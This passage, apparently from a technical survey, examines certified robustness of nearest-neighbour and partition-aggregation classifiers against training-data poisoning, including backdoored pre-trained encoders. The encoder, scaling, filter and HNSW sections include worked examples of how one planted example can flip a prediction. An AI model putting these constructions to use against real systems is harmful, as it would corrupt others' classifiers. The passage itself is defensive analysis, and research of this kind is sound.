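If the quick check fails, Li and colleagues run a search. For each candidate k, they use the binary search described earlier to find m, the smallest number of nearby removals that could change the label. A set of removals that changes the prediction at this k must include at least m of the k + n closest examples, so the search can skip sets that include fewer. With 1,000 training examples, n = 5, k = 5 and m = 3, this cuts the number of sets to check from about 8.3 trillion to 59 million.

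For each remaining set, the program deletes the examples, tunes k again and repeats the prediction. Tuning k on MNIST from scratch may take 30 minutes, so the program stores the original cross-validation results and rechecks only validation examples that the deletions could affect. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Certified:** the quick check succeeded, or the search tried every remaining set and the label never changed.
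- **Falsified:** the search found at most n examples whose removal changes the label, and it returns them as evidence.
- **Unknown:** time ran out, which in these experiments meant 30 minutes per test input.

When a prediction is falsified, the user cannot tell whether the clean data would have led to the same label. This does not prove an attack, because the removed examples may all be clean.

The search also assumes that the remaining examples stay in their original cross-validation groups after a deletion. Software that reshuffles the data or forms groups by row number can move many examples to different groups after one deletion, which may change k again. Assigning examples to groups by a hash of their content prevents this. The quick check is valid either way, because it covers every candidate k.

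Li and colleagues compared their method with the fixed-k formula on the same data. The certified shares for fixed k can be calculated from the unknown shares they report.

| Share of test predictions | MNIST, n = 180 | CIFAR-10, n = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by the full method | 75.0% | 36.0% |
| Falsified by the full method | 23.0% | 64.0% |
| Unknown under the full method | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Certified with fixed k | 61.9% | 10.0% |
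| Unknown with fixed k | 38.1% | 90.0% |

The full method certifies more predictions than the fixed-k formula, even though it also covers tuning, because it has to withstand a weaker attacker. On MNIST, the formula covers 180 modifications or additions, while the full method covers only 180 removals. Removals can change most of the CIFAR-10 predictions that the formula left unresolved. The full method took longer, averaging 47 seconds per input on MNIST and 558 on CIFAR-10, against about one second for the formula.

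On four smaller datasets, the fixed-k formula certified nothing at the largest budgets tested, probably because of the k/2 ceiling. One of these budgets was 97 changes, which takes at least 194 voters to certify. The full method also did poorly on a letter-recognition dataset, where it falsified 94.4% of the predictions at n = 190. The dataset has 18,999 training examples in 26 classes, so 190 removals could delete about a quarter of an average class.

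None of these percentages is a certified accuracy, because the method never uses the true label of a test input. Counting the certified predictions that are also correct would give a bound on test accuracy, but only against an attacker who removes examples.

The experiments also do not show how often tuning makes a difference, because Li and colleagues do not report how many falsified predictions depended on a change in k. They say that m was never 0 in their tests, and m is 0 exactly when some candidate k already gives a different label. Taken literally, this means that no prediction on any dataset depended on which candidate the user picked, which is hard to believe when k ranges from 1 to about 5,000 on CIFAR-10. A proof that ignores indirect influence has a gap, but we do not know how easily an attacker could exploit it.

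### Features and encoders

The vote count works only if changing one training example leaves the features of all the others unchanged. Jia and colleagues meet this condition in their main experiments by using a fixed formula that computes each image's features from the edges in that image alone. They avoided the pre-trained model used in earlier work because an attacker might have poisoned it.

Some systems instead use an encoder, a neural network that turns each input into a list of numbers. If developers train the encoder on the same data that later supplies the votes, one poisoned example may change the numbers for every training example and for the test input. The whole set of neighbours can then change, so e* is not valid for the system.

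Attackers who can only flip labels are an exception. If the encoder learns from the inputs without their labels, flipping labels does not change the embeddings, so e* still holds. Levine and Feizi use the same idea in their method for label-flip attacks. For other attacks, a defender could split the data into parts, train a separate encoder and nearest-neighbour classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. Levine and Feizi's guarantee, which is computed from the vote counts, would then replace e*.

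Many developers download an encoder someone else trained, as Jia and colleagues did with CLIP. Their budget e counts changes to the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images but not to the 400 million image-text pairs CLIP learned from, so the guarantee depends on CLIP being clean.

This assumption can fail in two ways, according to the threat model in *DEFUSE* (2026). An attacker may slip poisoned images into the pre-training data, or may control the training and release the encoder on a public platform. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) credits Carlini and Terzis with first demonstrating the data-poisoning route, and describes a later attack, BadEncoder, that changes the encoder's parameters directly.

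In the threat model of *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025), the attacker adds a small set of images to the training data without knowing the network's design or the training settings. Ordinary testing may not reveal the backdoor, because backdoored encoders appear benign on clean inputs (*BackdoorIDS*, 2026).

A poisoned encoder can even produce very large certified sizes. Suppose k is 5,000 and the encoder places every image with a certain trigger among the trucks. The nearest neighbours of a cat picture with that trigger may then be all 5,000 training images of trucks. The vote is unanimous, so e* is 2,499 or 2,500, depending on the tie-breaking order. No attack of that size on the labelled data can change the prediction, but the prediction is wrong, and the attacker never touched the labelled data.

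Detection can reduce this risk. *DEFUSE* describes a method that reconstructs an image from the encoder's output and checks whether it is consistent in meaning with the original. *BackdoorIDS* describes one that needs only the test input and the suspect encoder. But neither method gives a budget of pre-training changes that we could add to e. Attackers may also target both stages, and *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) describes tests of a defence against five attacks on encoders and seven on the labelled data. A certified accuracy that relies on a downloaded encoder should therefore name the encoder and state the assumption that it is clean.

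### Scaling

Features often have different units, so developers rescale them before measuring distances. A common method subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, and another divides by the feature's range. If these statistics are computed from the training set, one extreme example can change every distance.

Consider a test input with nine stars and nine triangles nearby. The stars differ from it by 1 in the first feature only, and the triangles by 2 in the second feature only. Both features run from 0 to 10 in the training set, so dividing by the range puts the stars at distance 0.1 and the triangles at 0.2. With k = 9, stars win by nine votes to none and e* is 4. An attacker then adds one example whose second feature is 100. The range of that feature grows to 100, which moves the triangles to distance 0.02, and they now win by nine votes to none. The added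 example is too far away to vote, so its label makes no difference.

Fixed ranges avoid the problem. Pixel values have known limits, and the developers can take limits for other features from trusted data and keep them fixed.

If the scaling must come from untrusted data, the defender needs a limit on how far the attacker can shift it. Averages and ranges have no such limit, because one value can be arbitrarily large. The median is better, since e changes can move it by at most e places in the sorted list. The defender can then calculate the smallest and largest possible distance to each training example.

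Li and colleagues handle uncertain distances this way in their fairness paper, although the uncertainty there comes from small changes to the test input. Suppose k = 3 and five examples lie at distances of 1–3, 2–4, 4–6, 5–7 and 10–12. At least three examples are within 6, so the fifth cannot be among the three nearest, but any of the other four might be. The defender then assumes the worst choice of three voters from those four and calculates e* from that vote. The same calculation would work for uncertain scaling.

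Label flips can't affect scaling that uses only the inputs, but they may affect methods for balancing the classes. In the same paper, Li and colleagues describe downsampling and upweighting as preparation for their experiments, which their certificate doesn't cover. If such a step uses the labels, one flip can change which other examples remain or how much weight they get.

### Duplicates and outliers

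Filtering out suspicious examples can undermine a guarantee, even though it only removes data. If the filter compares examples with each other, an attacker can make it delete clean ones. For example, a rule that Wilson proposed in 1972, and that Jia and colleagues mention among related defences, deletes every training example whose label differs from the majority among its three nearest neighbours.

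One planted example can make this rule reverse the classifier's prediction. Suppose nine stars surround a test input, and with k = 9 they win the vote unanimously, so e* is 4. The stars are far apart, and each has one triangle just behind it. Each star's three nearest neighbours are that triangle and two other stars, so the filter keeps the star. The triangles also survive, because each has other triangles near it. An attacker then plants one triangle right beside the test input, closer to every star than the other stars are. Each star now has two triangles among its three nearest neighbours, so the filter deletes all nine stars. It also deletes the planted triangle, whose own nearest neighbours are stars. The nine triangles behind the stars become the test input's nearest neighbours, and the vote is nine to none for triangle.

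This arrangement needs inputs with several features, which real data usually have. An auditor who looked only at the filtered data would find no poisoned examples.

The guarantee still holds if a filter checks each example by itself, such as by rejecting images below a minimum size, because one change before filtering then causes at most one change after it. The same is true of deleting exact copies when both input and label must match. This fails if the deletion rule ignores labels or also removes near-copies, because one planted example may then displace several clean ones. For such filters, the defender needs a limit c on the number of changes that one change to the raw data can cause in the filtered data. A certified size of e* on the filtered data then guarantees a certified size of e*/c, rounded down, on the raw data.

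Cleaning is also hard to analyse when a dataset contains contradictory records. Two records might list different dates of birth for the same patient, and there may be several ways to remove such conflicts by deleting records. *Certifiable Robustness for Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Fan and Koutris, 2022) studies whether kNN gives the same label for every consistent version of the data. A fast algorithm exists for some sets of consistency rules, but for all others the problem is coNP-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm.

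### Approximate search

Large systems rarely compare a query with every stored example. Many use HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), a graph that links each example to some of its neighbours. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) lists Azure AI Search, Amazon OpenSearch Service and Elasticsearch among the products that use it. A search starts at one point in the graph and follows links towards the query. This is fast but can miss some of the query's true nearest neighbours, and which ones it misses depends on the other examples in the graph.

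One change can therefore remove several voters. When a new example takes the place of a deleted one, the software rewires the links around it. Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, show that an untouched example can lose its only incoming link this way, after which no search can reach it unless the search starts there. They repeatedly deleted and reinserted a random 5% of a standard dataset. After about 3,000 rounds, 3% to 4% of the examples were unreachable.

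Suppose all nine votes come from stars, so that e* is 4, and one other example holds the only links to five of those stars. If an attacker replaces that example and the rewiring cuts off the five stars, five triangles may take their places and win five to four. Xiao and colleagues' experiment used random deletions, so it does not show how easily an attacker could arrange this, but a proof has to rule it out.

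The order of the data matters too. Elliott and Clark (2024), in *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall*, measured recall, the share of true nearest neighbours that the search finds. Changing only the order in which they inserted examples shifted recall by up to about 12 percentage points, and changing the order of product categories in real shopping catalogues shifted it by up to 8. Two training sets that differ only in order have a poisoning size of zero, yet the classifier may give different predictions. Even clean accuracy can therefore vary unless the order is fixed.

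Searching more widely helps in practice but does not restore the proof. *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations* (Indyk and Xu, 2023) constructs datasets on which HNSW needs time proportional to the size of the dataset to reach reasonable accuracy. Approximation does not happen to protect against poisoning either. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), an attack that added 1% malicious entries worked about as well on three approximate indexes as on exact search.

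The fix is to use exact search for any prediction that needs a certificate. On MNIST this means 60,000 distance calculations per image, which a computer can do quickly. On much larger datasets, a defender could use approximate search for routine queries and exact search only for important ones, taking both the label and the certificate from the exact search.

### Auditing a reported figure

Someone who receives a certified accuracy for a nearest-neighbour system can check it with these questions:

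1. **How did the developers choose k or r?** Look for a value frozen before anyone used the untrusted data, or a certificate that covers every candidate.
2. **Where do the features come from?** A fixed formula is safe. For an encoder, ask who trained it and on what data, and whether the report states the assumption that it is clean.
3. **Which numbers did the software calculate from the training set?** Averages, ranges, class weights and learned distance measures all belong on this list.
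4. **Does e count changes to the raw data or to the filtered data?** If it counts changes to filtered data, ask how many of those one raw change can cause.
5. **Is the search exact, and does each neighbour have one equal vote?** The settings of the search library should answer both.
6. **Do fixed orders settle ties?** Running the system twice on reshuffled data should give the same predictions.
7. **Which changes does the budget allow?** A figure for removals does not cover additions or modifications.
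8. **Did the developers count only correct predictions?** If they never used the true labels, the figure measures stability.

The auditor can also test the system by changing one training example, rebuilding everything from the raw data, and comparing the voters for each test input before and after. If more than one voter has been replaced for any input, the vote-counting proof does not apply to that system. Good choices for the changed example include extreme values, near-copies of existing examples and points close to a class boundary. Passing the test does not prove that the guarantee holds, since some other change might replace several voters.

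## Published results and how to compare them

In 2022, Jia and colleagues published a comparison of kNN and rNN with bagging and Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), the leading methods with comparable guarantees at the time. The nearest-neighbour classifiers had higher certified accuracy on both image datasets, partly because of voting by neighbours, but also because of how the researchers counted changes to the training data and which features they used.

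### The 2022 experiments

Jia and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10. They turned every image into a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a list of numbers that records how strongly edges run in each direction in each small patch. They compared images by ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in their lists. They set k to 5,000 on both datasets and r to 4 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, where the lists have a different length, they set r to 20 by default and 21 in the comparison with other methods.

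Most methods can gain robustness by giving up clean accuracy, so the researchers tuned the competing methods until all four had similar CA(0). With these settings, bagging trained each voter on 20 random images for MNIST and 300 for CIFAR-10, and DPA split MNIST into 2,500 parts and CIFAR-10 into 500.

With 1,000 poisoned examples on MNIST, rNN's certified accuracy was 22.9 percentage points above bagging's and 40.8 above DPA's. It was also higher than kNN's when many examples were poisoned, which Jia and colleagues attribute to joint certification.

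We can work out the absolute values from these leads. Modifying an example can corrupt two of DPA's voters, so DPA with 2,500 voters cannot certify any prediction against more than 625 modifications. Its certified accuracy at 1,000 modifications must therefore be 0, which puts rNN at 40.8% and bagging at 17.9%. Without joint certification, which adds 15.1 points, rNN would have 25.7% and lead bagging by only 7.8 points.

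The common clean accuracy was probably about 94% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10, assuming the DPA voters were about as good as Levine and Feizi's. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi's ensembles had a clean accuracy of 95.85% with 1,200 parts and 93.36% with 3,000. On CIFAR-10, they had 55.65% with 250 parts and 44.52% with 1,000.

For backdoor attacks, Jia and colleagues added the white square described earlier to each test image. For both kNN and rNN, certified accuracy was similar to that on clean test images. The researchers explain that the square does not change the label a classifier trained on clean data gives an image.

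Their last experiment replaced the HOG features on CIFAR-10 with features from CLIP, a pre-trained image encoder assumed to be clean. With 500 poisoned examples, this raised kNN's certified accuracy by 43.0 points, so the new figure must be at least 43%. No change to the proof or the voting rule in these experiments made as large a difference.

### How bagging and DPA certify a prediction

DPA's hash puts each training example in only one part, so adding or removing an example affects one voter, which can at worst switch from the winning label to the runner-up. The prediction therefore survives

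$$\left\lfloor \frac{s_a - s_b + t - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions and removals, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. This always equals e*, the certified size for nearest neighbours, but in DPA a modification uses up two of the changes, because the altered example may leave one part and enter another.

In bagging, the attacker gains control of every voter whose random sample contains a poisoned example. If the attacker modifies e of N training examples and each voter learns from b random draws, the expected share of corrupted voters is

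$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{e}{N}\right)^b$$

The prediction is safe if the winning label's lead, as a share of all votes, is more than twice this number. The vote shares are estimates, so the guarantee is slightly smaller in practice.

Jia and colleagues explain their lead partly by saying that each poisoned example corrupts several voters in bagging and DPA but only one in kNN and rNN. This is not true on average for bagging on MNIST, where, with 1,000 voters and samples of 20, each training image appears in an average of about 0.33 samples. The share of votes that one modification can corrupt is a fairer comparison, and the next table gives it for their settings. The last column gives the largest number of modifications that even a unanimous prediction can survive.

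| Dataset and method | Setting | Votes corrupted per modification | Largest possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, kNN | k = 5,000 | 0.02% | 2,500 |
| MNIST, bagging | samples of 20 | 0.03% | 2,043 |
| MNIST, DPA | 2,500 parts | 0.08% | 625 |
| CIFAR-10, kNN | k = 5,000 | 0.02% | 2,500 |
| CIFAR-10, bagging | samples of 300 | 0.6% | 115 |
| CIFAR-10, DPA | 500 parts | 0.4% | 125 |

With 1,000 modifications on MNIST, the attacker controls up to 20% of the votes in kNN and about 29% in bagging, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 40 percentage points in kNN and more than 57 in bagging. DPA would need more than 4,000 parts of about 15 images each, and almost all the classifiers trained on those parts would have to vote for the same class.

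On CIFAR-10, the other two methods can't certify any predictions at 500 modifications, the budget in the CLIP experiment, so any lead for kNN at that budget would equal its own certified accuracy. A comparison at 50 modifications would be more informative, because all three methods can certify some predictions there.

### How the budget changes the ranking

Suppose each method predicts the same label with a vote margin of 1,001. The guarantees depend on what the attacker may do:

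| Attacker | kNN | rNN | DPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifies examples | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Only adds examples | at least 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

kNN's guarantee against modifications is twice DPA's. kNN may have no advantage if the attacker can only add examples, because an added example can replace a vote for the winner with one for the runner-up, just as a corrupted DPA voter can. Part of kNN's reported lead therefore comes from counting a modification as one change. rNN keeps its two-to-one advantage against additions, but joint certification does not improve its guarantee against them.

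kNN's advantage can also disappear when the attacker only flips labels. In practice, Levine and Feizi's hash uses the sum of an image's pixel values and ignores its label. A relabelled image then stays in the same part and corrupts one voter, so DPA would also survive 500 flips.

The ranking of bagging and DPA also varies. On MNIST with 1,000 modifications, bagging beat DPA by 17.9 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with 10 poisoned examples, Wang and colleagues report certified accuracy above 46% for DPA and below 40% for bagging, though they acknowledge that the bagging figures cover a more general attacker. Both rankings can be correct because they concern different datasets, settings and poisoning budgets.

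### Choosing k or r

A larger k lowers CA(0) but makes the certified-accuracy curve fall more slowly. If the 100 nearest neighbours of a test image vote 95 to 5 for the correct label, the certified size with t = 0 is 44. If its 5,000 nearest neighbours vote 3,000 to 800, the correct label has a smaller share of the votes, but the certified size is 1,099, which raises the curve at large poisoning sizes. Another image may be classified correctly with k = 100 but wrongly with k = 5,000 because most of the extra neighbours belong to another class, and this lowers CA(0).

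Class size limits the vote margin that a larger k can produce. On CIFAR-10, a unanimous vote with k = 5,000 includes every training image in the class, so increasing k further only adds votes for other labels. With k = 14,000, the winner has at most 5,000 votes and the other nine classes share at least 9,000, so one of them must have 1,000 or more. The largest possible margin therefore falls from 5,000 to 4,000. With k = 50,000, every class gets 5,000 votes and the tie-breaking order decides every prediction. MNIST has about 6,000 images per class, so k could be slightly larger before the largest possible margin starts to fall.

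The best k therefore depends on the budget e. Using trusted data, a defender can compute certified accuracy at e for several values of k above the minimum of 2e, discard those with unacceptable clean accuracy, and fix k at the remaining value with the highest certified accuracy. This takes little computation, because one sorted list of neighbours per test input gives the votes for every k.

The same procedure works for r, but the distances depend on the features, so a good r for one dataset or encoder may be useless for another. Jia and colleagues could keep k at 5,000 for both datasets, but needed an r five times larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

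DPA has a similar trade-off in its number of parts. More parts mean more votes, but each voter learns from fewer examples. On MNIST, half the test images were still correct and certified at 448 changes with 1,200 parts, and at 509 changes with 3,000 parts. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 parts lowered this number from 9 to 5, because the individual voters became much less accurate.

Wang and Feizi suggest that the practical limit on the number of parts is the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples needed to train an accurate classifier. They tested DPA on a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A single model classified 52.5% of the test images correctly, but accuracy fell to 35.9% with three parts and 18.3% with 16. Using 16 parts therefore reduced accuracy by about two-thirds and gave only a weak guarantee, since even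 a unanimous vote among 16 voters can withstand at most eight changes.

### Voting rule or features?

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, examined whether nearest neighbours did better because of how they vote or because of the knowledge of images built into their features. They built a DPA ensemble for CIFAR-10 in which each voter was a small rNN classifier that used the same HOG features and abstained when no training image was in range. The ensemble's certified-accuracy curves looked similar to those of ordinary kNN and rNN.

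They conclude that nearest-neighbour voting is not a stronger defence than DPA, and that its advantage came from learning more from few examples, at least when low clean accuracy is acceptable. This seems right for CIFAR-10. The HOG formula already builds in the importance of edges, whereas a neural network trained on 100 images has to learn it from those images.

Levine and Feizi's results for label-flip attacks also show that good features make it possible to use many more parts. When CIFAR-10 is split into 1,000 parts, each voter has about 50 labelled images. Voters trained only on those images averaged 23.2% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for voters that also used features learned from the whole training set without its labels.

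Better training can also help. Wang, Levine and Feizi trained DPA's voters on a wider range of automatically distorted copies of their training images. On CIFAR-10, each voter then needed only half as much data for the same accuracy, so the ensemble could have twice as many voters. It tolerated attacks roughly twice as large at similar certified accuracy. On the German traffic signs, the attack size it tolerated more than tripled.

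Comparing kNN on CLIP features with DPA on raw pixels would mostly measure the value of CLIP's pre-training, so a fair test of two voting methods should give both the same features.

### Finite Aggregation

Wang and colleagues improved DPA's guarantee with Finite Aggregation, which splits the training set into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several voters, while keeping the amount of data per voter the same. One poisoned example then reaches more voters, but the number of voters grows in proportion, so the corrupted share stays the same.

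The gain comes from checking how those voters voted before the attack. Suppose four voters use the same piece, and two of them voted for cat, one for dog and one for owl. The ensemble predicts cat, and the attacker wants it to predict dog. If the attacker controls all four voters, switching each cat vote to dog reduces cat's margin over dog by two, and switching the owl vote reduces it by one. The dog vote stays the same. The margin therefore shrinks by five, whereas a proof made without using the earlier votes would have to allow for eight.

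In general, if P is the number of parts that DPA would use, a change in piece j reduces the winner's lead, as a share of all votes, by at most

$$\frac{1 + a_j - b_j}{P}$$

where a_j and b_j are the shares of the piece's voters that chose the winner and the rival. DPA has to assume 2/P for every change. To certify a prediction against a given number of additions and removals, Finite Aggregation adds up that many of the largest reductions and checks that the lead is bigger. It repeats this for every rival label.

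The table compares the two methods, with budgets counted by symmetric difference. Each figure is the share of test images that are classified correctly and individually certified.

| Dataset | P | Voters per piece | Budget | DPA | Finite Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 32 | 200 | 86.45% | 88.49% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 32 | 400 | 61.78% | 64.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 32 | 10 | 46.44% | 50.31% |
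| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 16 | 20 | 34.01% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 16 | 50 | 13.55% | 15.79% |

Finite Aggregation hardly changed clean accuracy, but it required more computation. On MNIST, it trained 38,400 voters, 32 times as many as DPA. A later method, Run-Off Election, adds a second round of voting. According to Wang and Feizi, this raises the guarantees of both DPA and Finite Aggregation.

Finite Aggregation certified 15.79% of CIFAR-10 images against a total of 50 additions and removals, which covers 25 modifications because each modification is one removal and one addition. kNN with CLIP features certified at least 43% against 500 modifications. The kNN budget is 20 times larger, but so much of the difference may come from CLIP that we can learn little about the voting rules from this comparison.

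### Results from 2024 to 2026

Much of the newer work changes the attacker or the task, so its figures do not directly replace those above.

*FCert* (2024) presents a method for few-shot classification, where each class has only a few labelled examples and a large pre-trained model supplies the features. It relies on at least K − T of the K examples in a class staying clean when an attacker alters T of them. The number of changes it certifies against is exact, because some attack with one more change can succeed. Plain kNN is at a disadvantage in this setting. With ten labelled examples per class and k = 10, its guarantee cannot exceed five changes.

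*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) introduces a related method, LeFCert. On CIFAR-FS, a few-shot image benchmark, LeFCert had a certified accuracy of 96% with three poisoned examples. The researchers report improvements of 33% over FCert, 60% over DPA and 100% over kNN. These appear to be relative gains, since they also describe 94% against 37% as a 154% improvement. If so, FCert would have certified about 72%, DPA 60% and kNN 48%. LeFCert's 96% is not directly comparable with rNN's 40.8% on MNIST, because LeFCert's budget was three changes and rNN's was 1,000.

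Rose and Oprea combined bagging with random noise, training 10,000 voters for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. On MNIST's ones and sevens, they certified over 45% of test images with 2% of the training set (about 260 images) poisoned. The attacker could add a trigger and move each training or test image by a distance of at most 1, but could not change labels. An older method that adds noise without sampling gave no useful guarantee once more than 0.5% of the training set was poisoned.

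*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* describes how to tighten DPA-style guarantees against label flips by calculating how many flips each voter can withstand, whereas DPA counts a voter as corrupted after one flip. With robust voters, an ensemble with few parts gave stronger guarantees than one with many. The exact calculation applies only to sufficiently wide neural networks, so it does not yet extend to ordinary ones.

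*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead uses training that limits each example's influence on the model and adds noise. The researchers report better certified accuracy than an earlier analysis of the same kind of training. They also compared their results with a corrected version of that analysis, which they produced. Their DPA baseline used 100 parts on CIFAR-10 and 100 to 200 on MNIST. DPA cannot certify more than 100 changes with 200 parts, but Levine and Feizi used 3,000 parts and certified half of the MNIST test images against 509 changes. Using fewer parts is reasonable if high clean accuracy matters, but such a baseline does not show the best DPA can do on MNIST.

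### How large could a certificate be?

According to the Lethal Dose Conjecture, if the most efficient possible learner needs n clean examples to classify a given test input accurately, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. This limit is stated only up to an unspecified constant factor. The number of poisoned examples is the number added plus the number removed, and the attacker is assumed to know the distribution of the clean data.

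Intuitively, if N/n of the N training examples are poisoned, a random sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average. A learner that needs n examples therefore no longer reliably gets a clean sample.

Wang and colleagues prove this scaling in three simplified settings. In the easiest, each class has exactly one input, as if a perfect encoder had already grouped the images and only the groups' labels were missing. The number of examples the learner needs is then proportional to the number of classes. In the hardest, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner has to memorise them and needs a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. In the third, each class forms a round cloud of points, and the required number grows as the test input gets closer to the boundary between two clouds. The claim is still a conjecture for real image data.

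DPA comes close to this limit if its voters learn efficiently. When each voter trains on n examples, the number of changes DPA tolerates is roughly

$$\frac{\text{winner's share of votes} - \text{runner-up's share}}{2} \times \frac{N}{n}$$

When CIFAR-10 is split into 50 parts, n is 1,000 and N/n is 50. A lead of 40 percentage points would then guarantee the prediction against 10 changes, close to the 9 that Levine and Feizi measured for half of the test images.

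We can also use the conjecture to check whether the nearest-neighbour results are plausible. On MNIST, 1,000 modifications count as 2,000 additions and removals, or one for every 30 training images. If the constant is close to one, the images that rNN certified at that budget should be recognisable from about 30 labelled examples, or three per digit. For CIFAR-10 with CLIP, 500 modifications correspond to about 50 labelled examples, or five per class. Both numbers seem reasonable for easy images and good features.

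The limit depends on n, so better features can raise it. Even with perfect features, n is proportional to the number of classes. With ten classes, the limit is then some fraction of a tenth of the training set, up to the unknown constant, which is at most thousands of images for CIFAR-10. kNN's ceiling of 2,500 modifications is already of this order, so future gains on this dataset are more likely to come from certifying more images at large budgets than from raising the ceiling.

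### What a comparable report contains

A report should state the attacker's budget, the size of the training set, CA(0), the features and their source, and the values of k, r or the number of parts.

A full curve of certified accuracy across budgets is better than a figure at one selected budget, and all its points should come from the same classifier. The figures that Wang and colleagues quote for DPA on CIFAR-10, over 46% at 10 changes and about 34% at 20, come from different ensembles, with 50 and 250 parts respectively. The 50-part ensemble certifies only 19.36% at 20 changes.

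The report should state whether the bound is deterministic. For probabilistic methods such as bagging, Wang and colleagues note that the chance of at least one false certificate keeps growing as a deployed system handles more inputs. The report should also state whether the bound comes from individual or joint certification, because the terms vary. Wang and colleagues call the individual figure "certified fraction" and the joint one "certified accuracy". For DPA on CIFAR-10 with one change to the training data, the certified fraction is 67.85% and the certified accuracy is 68.79%.

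Here are two of the MNIST results set out in this way:

| | rNN | Finite Aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Jia and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| Training examples | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Budget | 1,000 changes, counted by poisoning size | 400 changes, counted by symmetric difference |
| Certified accuracy at that budget | 40.8% (inferred) | 64.34% |
| CA(0) | about 94% (estimated) | 95.94% |
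| Features | HOG, a fixed formula | learned by each voter from its own data |
| Setting | r = 4 | P = 1,200, 32 voters per piece |
| Bound | deterministic, joint | deterministic, individual |

These figures do not show which method is better on MNIST. The second budget covers 200 modifications, so 64.34% should be compared with rNN's certified accuracy at a poisoning size of 200.
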